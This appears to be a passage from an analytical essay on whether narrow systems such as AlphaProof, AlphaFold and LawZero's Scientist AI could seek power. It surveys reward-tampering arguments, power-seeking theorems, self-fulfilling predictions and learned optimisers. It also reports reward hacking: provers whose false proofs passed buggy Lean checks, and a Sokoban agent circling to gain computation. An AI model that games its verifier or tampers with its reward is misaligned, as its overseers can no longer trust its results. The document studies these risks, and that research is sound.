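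An objective can be purely mathematical and still fail the condition on objectives. A prover that tried to prove as many theorems as possible this year would have a reason to keep running, because it can't prove anything while it is off. AlphaProof's score covers one proof at a time and doesn't count what happens to the prover afterward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that systems with broadly scoped misaligned goals will tend to seek power. DeepMind can read AlphaProof's reward in its own code, but it can't read the network's learned goal that way, and experiments with CoinRun show that a learned goal can differ from the reward.

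A system that can't represent being switched off can't plan to prevent it. AlphaProof's search tree contains only proof positions, but the network that suggests tactics was first trained on code and text, so it may retain some information about computers. Such information would fall far short of the strategic awareness that Carlsmith describes, but it means AlphaProof may not be completely unable to represent being switched off.

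Limits on a system's outputs matter even if it knows nothing about the world outside its domain, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not the system has any idea why it worked. If an odd piece of Lean code caused the surrounding software to record a finished proof, training would make that code more likely. No useful prover can be completely prevented from affecting things outside its domain, since people read its proofs and act on them. But these effects matter for training only if they can raise the score, and a mathematician's reaction to a proof can't raise AlphaProof's score.

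Minsky's agent took over the planet to get computing time. AlphaProof doesn't choose its own budget, but in principle it can get more computing time by failing, because the matchmaker that assigns its problems raises the search budget after each failure. It has no evident incentive to do so, because the score for each attempt excludes rewards from later attempts. If DeepMind scored AlphaProof on its total results over a month of training, failing on purpose could raise its score.

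If the condition on outputs held perfectly, the system could not take over anything by its own actions, whatever its goals. In practice, nobody can confirm that any of the four conditions holds perfectly for AlphaProof, so it helps to have several.

### Would a prover tamper with its own reward?

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reach a much more alarming conclusion about agents in general. Their argument is a good test for the four conditions because it applies even when designers reward exactly what they want, and doesn't depend on random goals.

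"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. An advanced agent would find it worthwhile to test this, for instance by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper rather than the one on the box, the agent learns that it can get the maximum forever by controlling the camera. It then has a reason to stop people from interfering, and to use ever more resources to make sure that they can't.

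The argument rests on six assumptions, and a prover confined to Lean does not meet all of them.

| Assumption | A prover confined to Lean |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does | Fails: Lean supplies the result of every tactic |
| When uncertain, it weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | Holds only for mathematics: the search tries unfamiliar tactics but doesn't investigate where the score comes from |
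| It has no strong bias against the idea that its reward comes from the physical machinery that delivers it | Unclear: it may have no concept of the machinery, but it was trained on code |
| Testing that idea is cheap | Fails if no tactic can affect the machinery |
| With a rich enough set of actions, it can probably do anything that theory doesn't rule out | Fails for purely mathematical tactics, but Lean code can do more unless software blocks it |
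| An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any game it is possible to win | Doesn't arise: the prover is in no contest with people |

The unknown environment is the clearest difference. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that programs for chess and Go have a known environment, because their designers can give them the code for the effects of their actions. He adds that nobody has such a program for the real world, so an agent doing most economically useful work would have to learn how the world responds. This is reassuring about provers, but it also suggests that the safety of a closed domain is hard to extend to most of the work people want AI to do.

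The agent in Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* plans over the long term, while AlphaProof's planning ends with the current proof. The interview lists building "myopic" agents, which care only about near-term rewards, as one way to avoid reward tampering.

The argument therefore doesn't apply to AlphaProof, mainly because Lean is a known environment and its tactics can't reach the reward machinery. The second reason depends on how secure the software around Lean is. If AlphaProof could run arbitrary programs on the machine that records its score, it would have a much wider range of actions. Testing the reward machinery might then take little effort, though AlphaProof would still have to work out that the machinery was there.

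Researchers also dispute whether the argument holds for general agents. Turner and Tadepalli note that although reward changes a network during training, the finished network won't necessarily pursue reward in new situations.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the theorems provide little support for fears of an AI takeover. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. An argument for fearing takeover needs the second claim, and he thinks neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

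Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues. First, they prove results about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but an agent could do both for a good purpose, such as saving the whales. Second, their counting argument gives strange results. If engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large enough network of harmless states that the agent could enter but never leave, the same argument would imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, so it matters little how many rearrangements of those values would favour something else. Thorstad gives the example that he could commit many crimes against an old lady crossing the street, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make him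 more likely to commit one.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of his argument, adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. The aim is to predict how systems will behave given the choices that designers actually make, such as confining a prover to Lean.

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to the 2024 version. Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries available to an agent, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others. An agent with randomly chosen goals is therefore more likely to choose survival. This argument doesn't count states,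 so Dreamland doesn't defeat it. An agent that waits outside Dreamland and can still enter later has every option Dreamland offers, plus others.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the few good ones, and these can require different kinds of power. His results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and a prover confined to Lean does not have that chance outside its domain.

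This reply preserves the claim that power is useful for most goals, but it doesn't answer the objection about the values that systems actually have. Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't argued that future systems will have anything like random goals. Thorstad seems right that nobody can work out from the theorems alone how likely a trained system is to seek power. To support his own optimism, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model knew what to say, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act over a long task.

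If Thorstad is right, building narrow systems instead of general ones improves safety less than its supporters think, because general systems are less dangerous than they assumed. The narrow systems would be no more dangerous, since the case for AlphaProof's safety depends on what AlphaProof can represent and reach, not on whether the power-seeking theorems hold for general agents.

However, Thorstad's reasons for optimism about general systems don't apply to narrow ones. He expects highly capable systems to understand that disempowering humanity is wrong, and he points out that many examples of AI learning the wrong goals come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys for their own sake when it was supposed to open chests. AlphaProof is far more capable than that agent, but nobody trained it to understand what people value either. If an engineer connected it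 to tools that reach beyond Lean, it would probably have no moral understanding to restrain it, and its safety would depend on whichever of the four conditions still held.

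## Whether a pure predictor can acquire goals

DeepMind rewards AlphaProof for reaching proofs, but it trained AlphaFold only to match known protein structures. A pure predictor like AlphaFold starts without any goal of influencing the world. It might still come to influence the world if its training favoured self-fulfilling predictions, or if the network developed an internal search with its own goal. These possibilities matter most for predictors with knowledge about people, such as LawZero's planned Scientist AI.

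### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors read its forecasts. If it forecasts a 50% chance of failure, enough people withdraw their money to make the chance exactly 50%. If it forecasts 95%, the panic is worse and the chance becomes 95%, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

The usual way to score such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of $p$ that makes the true probability $p$ has an expected loss of

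$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The expected log loss is about 0.69 for an accurate 50% forecast and 0.20 for an accurate 95% forecast. The system therefore gets a better score by announcing that banks will almost certainly fail, if the announcement itself makes failure that likely. This pressure exists even if the system has no goal of harming banks.

The pressure depends on how the developers use the outcomes. If they collect a year of results and adjust the network to fit them, a system that announced a 50% chance of failure has nothing to correct, because half the banks failed, and neither does a system that announced 95%, because 95% of them failed. But if the developers release two versions and keep the one with the lower error after a year, they will keep the one that ruins more banks.

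Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory around this difference. Let $\theta$ be the settings of a model, $\ell$ its loss, and $D(\theta)$ the data that result when people act on its predictions. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

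It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when the data change along with the model:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Only the optimal model is chosen partly for how its predictions change the world. Both bank forecasts are stable, but the 50% forecast cannot be optimal because the 95% forecast has a lower loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the optimal model depends on how strongly predictions affect the outcome, but the stable model does not.

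*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design called a counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. On a few randomly chosen occasions, software hides the system's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. Because an answer earns a reward only when nobody has seen it, influencing readers can't raise the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also concludes that the incentive vanishes, because the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

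### The loop between AlphaFold and its training data

Performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people, according to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026). A protein, by contrast, folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts. But the prediction can affect the scientific record of the protein's shape, and later versions of AlphaFold train on that record.

This can happen in X-ray crystallography, which produced many of the structures in the Protein Data Bank. A detector measures how brightly a crystal scatters X-rays but not the phases of the waves, which researchers also need to locate the atoms. They usually get approximate phases from a model of a similar protein, a method called molecular replacement. Researchers have used it for 74% of the crystallographic protein structures in the archive, according to *Using multiple computer-predicted structures as molecular replacement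 models*. The models traditionally came from related proteins with known structures, so older entries influenced newer ones long before AlphaFold.

AlphaFold's predictions now often serve as the starting model. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes a test on 215 structures whose phases researchers had originally recovered by extra experiments. Molecular replacement with AlphaFold predictions worked for 208 of them, and software then automatically built a good model for 87%. *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement* (Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 2 and other methods failed on only 3% of a large set of similar structures. Predictions could therefore influence most new crystal structures.

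The influence so far is harder to measure. Kovalevskiy and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, found about 850 entries up to January 2023 associated with a paper that used AlphaFold. That was about 0.4% of the archive, which passed 200,000 entries that year, according to RCSB PDB (2026), its American data centre. This figure is rough, because a paper may have used AlphaFold for something other than building the structure. It is also old. The archive had grown to more than 250,000 entries by the end of February 2026, and the share among the newer ones is probably much higher. RCSB PDB's *Enhanced Collection of Starting Models* describes a new field in the archive that records whether the starting model was experimental or computed, so a more direct measurement is now possible.

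When crystallographers start from an AlphaFold prediction, its errors don't necessarily remain in the final structure. They rebuild the model to fit their measurements, sometimes over several rounds of prediction and correction, as in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*. On the same 215 structures, the correlation with the experimental density maps averaged 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions and 0.86 for the structures in the archive, so the measurements contain plenty of information for correcting a prediction.

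*Errors in structural biology are not the exception* reports that less serious errors tend to persist and spread as researchers reuse structures for molecular replacement. Developers also train networks on predicted structures, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2, and *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design* warns that such structures may propagate systematic errors.

Suppose AlphaFold bends one kind of loop too sharply, and a few crystallographers leave the bend in their final structures. The next version trains on those structures and learns the mistake a little more firmly. The data are now biased toward AlphaFold's predictions, but AlphaFold has not acquired a goal, because training never favoured the bend for its effect on the archive of structures. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) reserved the word "agentic" for systems that achieve their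 goals robustly, despite randomness and even opponents. The bend isn't robust in this way. If crystallographers began correcting such loops, the bias would fade, and AlphaFold wouldn't look for another way to preserve it.

The loop would come closer to rewarding influence if DeepMind chose between versions of AlphaFold by how well each matched structures that researchers deposited after its release. A version could then get credit for errors it had spread. The effect would probably be tiny, and DeepMind could avoid it by testing only on structures researchers had solved without predictions.

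### Optimisers inside a network

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a different route in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for network settings that produce a low loss. A network can achieve a low loss by running its own search, in which it compares several options and picks the best by some internal measure. This measure only has to produce good results during training, so it may differ from the loss the developers wrote. If this internal measure referred to events in the world, a system trained only to predict could end up with a goal.

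AlphaFold may already contain something like an optimiser. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roney and Ovchinnikov withheld the evolutionary data and gave AlphaFold a series of candidate shapes for each protein. A score based on AlphaFold's outputs closely tracked the accuracy of the results, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold had learned an energy function, a measure of how well a shape suits a sequence, and that it needs evolutionary data or a known structure to help it search for the best shape.

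A narrow training set therefore doesn't rule out a learned optimiser, but it does limit what the optimiser could aim at. An internal measure learned from proteins could favour the wrong shape, for instance by preferring tightly packed molecules. It could hardly favour staying switched on, because the network has no evident way to represent being on or off. An optimiser that behaved well in training so that it could pursue something else later would need to represent even more, including that it was in training and that its developers could change it. Protein sequences and atomic coordinates contain almost no information about either.

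This protection depends on everything the network has trained on, so it is weaker for AlphaProof, whose network first trained on code and mathematical text.

### LawZero's safety case

LawZero wants Scientist AI to understand people, computers and its own effects, so LawZero can't rely on ignorance to keep the system safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a system can still be safe if nothing in its training makes it favor some outcomes over others.

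The predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an answer of 0.05. The target for training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a broad set of possible explanations of the world and updating on the evidence:

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x,D_n)$$

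Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, $P_0$ is the starting distribution and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ observations. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it doesn't depend on what happens when someone reads the answer. The target can still be wrong if the evidence is poor.

Ordinary language models learn to imitate text, and people write text to persuade, flatter and protect themselves. LawZero's design tries to avoid this imitation by relabelling the training data. Measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are labelled as facts. Nearly everything else is labelled as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. If a website publishes the claim that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that the website published it, and has to infer separately whether it is true. Training therefore requires "the claim is true" to be among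 the possible explanations for why somebody made it. Similarly, a sentence in which a character begs not to be switched off becomes evidence about its writer rather than an example to copy.

**Consequence invariance** requires that no part of training reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether real, predicted or merely desired. LawZero illustrates the problem with a Brazilian footballer who has to predict Brazil's World Cup results and could be right by predicting a loss and then playing badly. The rule removes any reward for making a prediction come true in this way. It also forbids developers from choosing between versions by their errors after release, which was the problem with the bank forecasts. Researchers can still add results they observe later to the dataset for a new training run as ordinary records, so the loop between AlphaFold and the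 Protein Data Bank would not by itself break the rule.

Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each second. Its probability of moving right equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 3/4 when the marker is to the left of +10 and 1/4 when it is to the right. But the mirror image of this world is equally likely in advance, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes the marker right at +5 must push it left equally hard at −5. A predictor that steers toward +10 breaks the symmetry because it pushes right in both places. A predictor that steers toward 0 doesn't break it, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require the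 symmetry only of the training process, since an imperfect predictor would break it through ordinary errors.

**Rare dangerous predictors.** Before releasing an answer, separate software uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm the designers have named. It withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In LawZero's example, the predictor estimates a 55% chance that a recipe for a deadly toxin would work, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the user gets no prediction. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its answers raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

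Causing a large harm would therefore usually require many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge about 100 crucial messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$$

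The theorem turns this idea into a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It sorts predictors into narrow bands by their loss, so that it compares only predictors that are about equally accurate. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when training begins with random networks, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

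$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\,R$$

If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be no more than one in a million. The limit holds for the average across bands because it holds in each band.

The hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks is not enough to rule them out, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare and training still finds them by reducing the loss. Consequence invariance is a good reason to expect a small $C$, since it removes the most obvious signal that could steer training toward dangerous predictors. But it doesn't prove that $C$ is small, because danger could happen to correlate with something else that training favours.

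The case for a small $R$ is weaker. A network's mistakes are not independent, and a single learned rule, such as ignoring harms that build up slowly, could cause all 10,000 at once. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but Bengio and colleagues warn that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors line up with changes to the predictor that hardly affect its loss. A learned optimiser would be a particularly worrying source of coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers dangerous predictors whatever their origin, which is true but doesn't show that predictors with such an optimiser are rare.

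Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly. They propose searching narrow bands of loss for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that $R$ is not small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is small. For now, the theorem is most useful for identifying what LawZero would have to establish.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the predictor. Its theorem covers a single predictor, not several interacting ones. The paper also notes that many answers could each pass the guardrail and still add up to a serious harm, so developers have to check the whole series. It lists requirements for contextualisation, the step that separates facts from claims, but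 does not give a finished algorithm.

### Does ignoring its own influence make a predictor less accurate?

A predictor that answers as though nobody will read the answer seems bound to be wrong about anything its readers can affect. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) makes this objection to the simplest counterfactual questions, because their assumption that nobody will read the answer is false once somebody reads it.

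Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this drawback in a small experiment. They trained a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the oracle's answer was public, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The oracle learned to predict profits with almost no error when its answers were hidden, but its public predictions were too low. For a company that would have made 6 if nobody had read the prediction, the oracle would predict 6, and the company would then make 7.8. The correct public answer was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

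LawZero's reply is that its predictor doesn't have to ignore its influence. Developers can ask what the probability would be if the system announced 0.5, and then ask the same question for 0.95 or any other number. Separate software looks for an announcement $q$ that would come true:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \text{do}(\text{announce } q)\big)$$

$Q$ is the predictor's estimate, and "do" means the software sets the announcement from outside. The predictor can account for its readers' reactions without any training signal that rewards it for causing them. This answers the objection in principle, but Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is still an open problem. One difficulty, which Heitzig also raises, is that people observe only what follows the announcement the system actually made.

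When several announcements would come true, the software also has to choose among them. For the banks, both 0.5 and 0.95 pass the test. LawZero requires the choice to follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with less predicted harm, which here would presumably be 0.5. Heitzig would rather remove the choice, because a capable system might learn to exploit any rule for making it. He proposes reporting a set of probabilities, fixed by a mathematical rule, that stays correct however the reader narrows it down. In his example of a startup whose prospects depend on the forecast, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. A version of his rule that includes all three gives the range from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves the system nothing to choose but is too wide to tell the founder much.

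### Lacking a motive and lacking knowledge

Scientist AI is meant to be safe because it has no goals. Such a system could stay safe however much it knows, so it could be useful for almost any question. But its safety depends on its entire training history, and an agent built around the predictor could supply the missing goal. A system that lacks knowledge is safer if an unwanted goal does appear, but it can't help with most questions, and training it on broader data could remove the protection.

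AlphaFold has both kinds of safety, since its loss doesn't reward effects on the world and its training data describe only molecules. The lack of knowledge is probably the more reliable protection, because outsiders can check the network's training data more easily than they can rule out an unexpected goal inside it. If LawZero's assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are were false, Scientist AI would lose much of the case for its safety, but AlphaFold would still lack any knowledge of off switches.

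## Experiments on planning and cheating in narrow systems

AlphaFold's apparent energy function suggests that a network trained only on proteins can contain something like an optimiser. The evidence is stronger for networks that play games, because researchers have changed the plans inside them and the moves changed as a result.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. It combines a network that suggests moves with a search that tries them out. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could have achieved this with rules of thumb about the current position, or it could have learned to work out future moves internally.

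Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the network's top move was different. They ran the network on the original board, but replaced its internal values for one square with the values from the altered board. A large change in the output meant the output depended on the information stored for that square.

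The square where the player's following move would land was unusually important. Replacing the network's values for that square in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding squares with an obvious role in the current move, the most influential other square produced an average reduction of only 0.55. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a network's internal values, predicted where the later move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random settings.

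Leela's developers had trained this network to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so it is a predictor in the same sense as AlphaFold. A predictor can therefore learn to look ahead, at least when its training targets come from a system that plans. Protein structures do not come from a planner, so the result is weaker evidence about AlphaFold.

The experiment covered only hard puzzles and one line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and concludes that learned habits can override its look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its behavior.

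### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in search or a model of the rules.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent sometimes started with an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. The routes also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it acted.

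This could still have been a by-product of some other process that chose the moves. To test that, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long path for a box. The agent normally takes the short path. They changed its internal state at chosen squares by adding a vector taken from the probe:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the state for the square at $(x,y)$, and $w_k$ is the vector for a particular plan, such as "never step here". The researchers added the "never" vector to squares along the short path and a vector for a direction at the start of the long path. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of the trials on its own movement and 56% to 81% of the trials on boxes, depending on which layer they changed. Random vectors of similar size worked in only 4% to 34% of trials.

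Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the plans more precisely in a similar network. They sorted its 96 memory channels into 59 that store routes and 37 that do not. Erasing what the route channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other channels. They also found the connections that extend a route one square at a time. When they strengthened these by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained only on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

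Researchers are less sure whether the agent compares complete plans. Bush and colleagues describe something like a search from both ends, with the agent rejecting bad routes. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) looked for a value attached to each competing plan and didn't find one, though they have low confidence in this negative result.

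The same paper reports a behaviour more relevant to power-seeking. The agent often walks in a circle at the start of a level, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. The network does a fixed amount of computation per step, so circling gives the agent more computation before it has to push a box. Its plan changes 60% faster while it is circling than at other times. The extra steps are worthwhile if they help it finish the level, which earns 10 points.

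This is a small but real example of instrumental convergence in a trained narrow system. The agent acquires computing time because it helps the agent win, and it can do so without any concept of a computer. This behavior also violates the condition that a narrow system cannot obtain computing time by acting. However, the agent has no move that would get it a second processor. It can only gain more turns on the same board, and the game ends after 120 steps.

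Researchers found plans inside this Sokoban agent, so we can't argue that narrow systems are safe because they only match patterns. A better argument is that their plans are limited in what they can refer to. This agent sees only Sokoban boards, and the plans found in it are routes across them. A probe finds only what its designers look for, so these experiments can't prove that the network represents nothing else. The reason to believe that it doesn't is that its training data contain only Sokoban boards.

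### Proofs that Lean should have rejected

AI theorem provers work in a more complex environment than a Sokoban board, and some have found flaws in it. Lean's guarantee that a proof is correct holds only if the surrounding software sends the complete proof through the kernel.

Kripner and Straka ran into this problem with their open rebuild of AlphaProof's method. Their prover communicated with Lean through an interface that did not always use the kernel to check what each tactic had filled in. The interface accepted 12 incorrect proofs that the prover found for problems in MiniF2F's validation set. Kripner and Straka print one of these proofs, which Lean itself rejected when it checked the whole proof. The interface's developers have since fixed the fault, and Kripner and Straka now check every finished proof directly in Lean.

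A similar fault affected a better-known system, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model received a reward of 1 for each proof that passed verification and 0 for any other. The large version solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a test set from an American university contest. A version about a hundredth of the size solved 13 problems that the large one had not. The small model often used an unusual technique for finite sets, which Ren and colleagues presented as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

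At least some of that apparent skill came from a software bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs to a bug in older versions of Lean. Two of these were PutnamBench solutions from the small model. Because of the bug, a tactic that only searches for a theorem that might help could report success without a complete proof passing Lean's kernel. One of the example proofs printed by Ren and colleagues uses this tactic in place of the problem's only hard step. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another suspicious attempt by the small model. It looks like an ordinary proof by induction, but when the researchers had Lean list the proof's assumptions, the list included a placeholder for an unproved step.

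Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". A few proofs are weak evidence for a claim about every loophole, and they don't show that the model represented the difference between a proof and a trick. One invalid proof that the software accepted by accident would be enough for training to reinforce the trick, so this specification gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive.

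These faults allow false proofs to be scored as correct, which does not resemble an attempt to gain power. But they show that a prover's real objective is whatever the surrounding software records as a success, which may not be a valid proof. Developers can close the known gaps with little effort by checking complete proofs in a patched version of Lean and listing the assumptions behind each one, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend.

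### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect checker would not guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended. One problem in PutnamBench concerns a function $f(x)=\sum_n c_n x^n$, where every $c_n$ is 0 or 1. The task is to prove that if $f(2/3)=3/2$, then $f(1/2)$ is irrational. The Lean translation left out a pair of brackets, so it was about $f(1)/2$ instead.

*Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating proof agents, explains why the Lean version is false. The sum for $f(1)$ grows without limit, and Lean assigns 0 to such a sum. Half of 0 is 0, which is rational. Maestro's agents disproved 22 targets across several test sets, most of which were false because of translation errors. In one case the mistake was in the original mathematics paper.

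Lean's conventions make such errors easy to miss. Dividing by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five test sets and got 4,833 warnings. About 400 came with a formal certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. The rest are only possible errors, and the total counts some problems more than once because many of the versions are copies of one another.

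A statement that is accidentally too easy is a more harmful mistake than a false one. A false statement may be exposed by a prover that also tries to disprove its targets, but a prover gets full credit for a valid proof of a statement that is too easy, and nothing draws attention to the mistake.

The same issue arises when people use Lean to verify software. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks in which an AI system has to write a program and prove that it meets a formal specification. They used agents built on three general-purpose models to look for mistakes, and judged 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators accepted all 80 findings. A program with a valid proof that it meets one of those specifications could still behave wrongly when run.

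AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean often make this mistake. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on research-level statements in which the best agent's Lean code compiled for 61.8% of the statements but matched the original meaning for only 11.2%. On a different test, the paper's own system raised the share of theorems and proofs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, translated correctly from 41.9% to 79.8%, so the problem is shrinking.

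Jana and colleagues point out that no algorithm can settle every question about whether a formal statement matches an ordinary-language one, so someone or something has to judge. A developer who wants to keep a prover's domain closed can base the reward only on Lean, but that reward doesn't measure whether the theorem is the right one. Adding a judge's opinion makes the reward more useful, but it also lets the prover score higher by influencing the judge, who is outside the domain.

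### A circuit that became a radio

The software faults occurred at the boundary of a formal system, but physical hardware has boundaries that its designers may not have considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls steadily. A computer controlled switches that connected transistors on a board. An evolutionary algorithm tried many wiring patterns, measured the output of each, and kept and varied the best ones.

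Some of the successful circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplified those signals instead of generating an oscillation. The measured output was what the algorithm selected for, though these circuits would presumably have failed in a room without computers.

Neither the circuits nor the algorithm had any information about radio. The algorithm found the signal because it could rearrange a physical device, and everything that affected the device's output also affected the score. A search can therefore use the outside world without knowledge from outside its domain, if the outside world can change the score during training.

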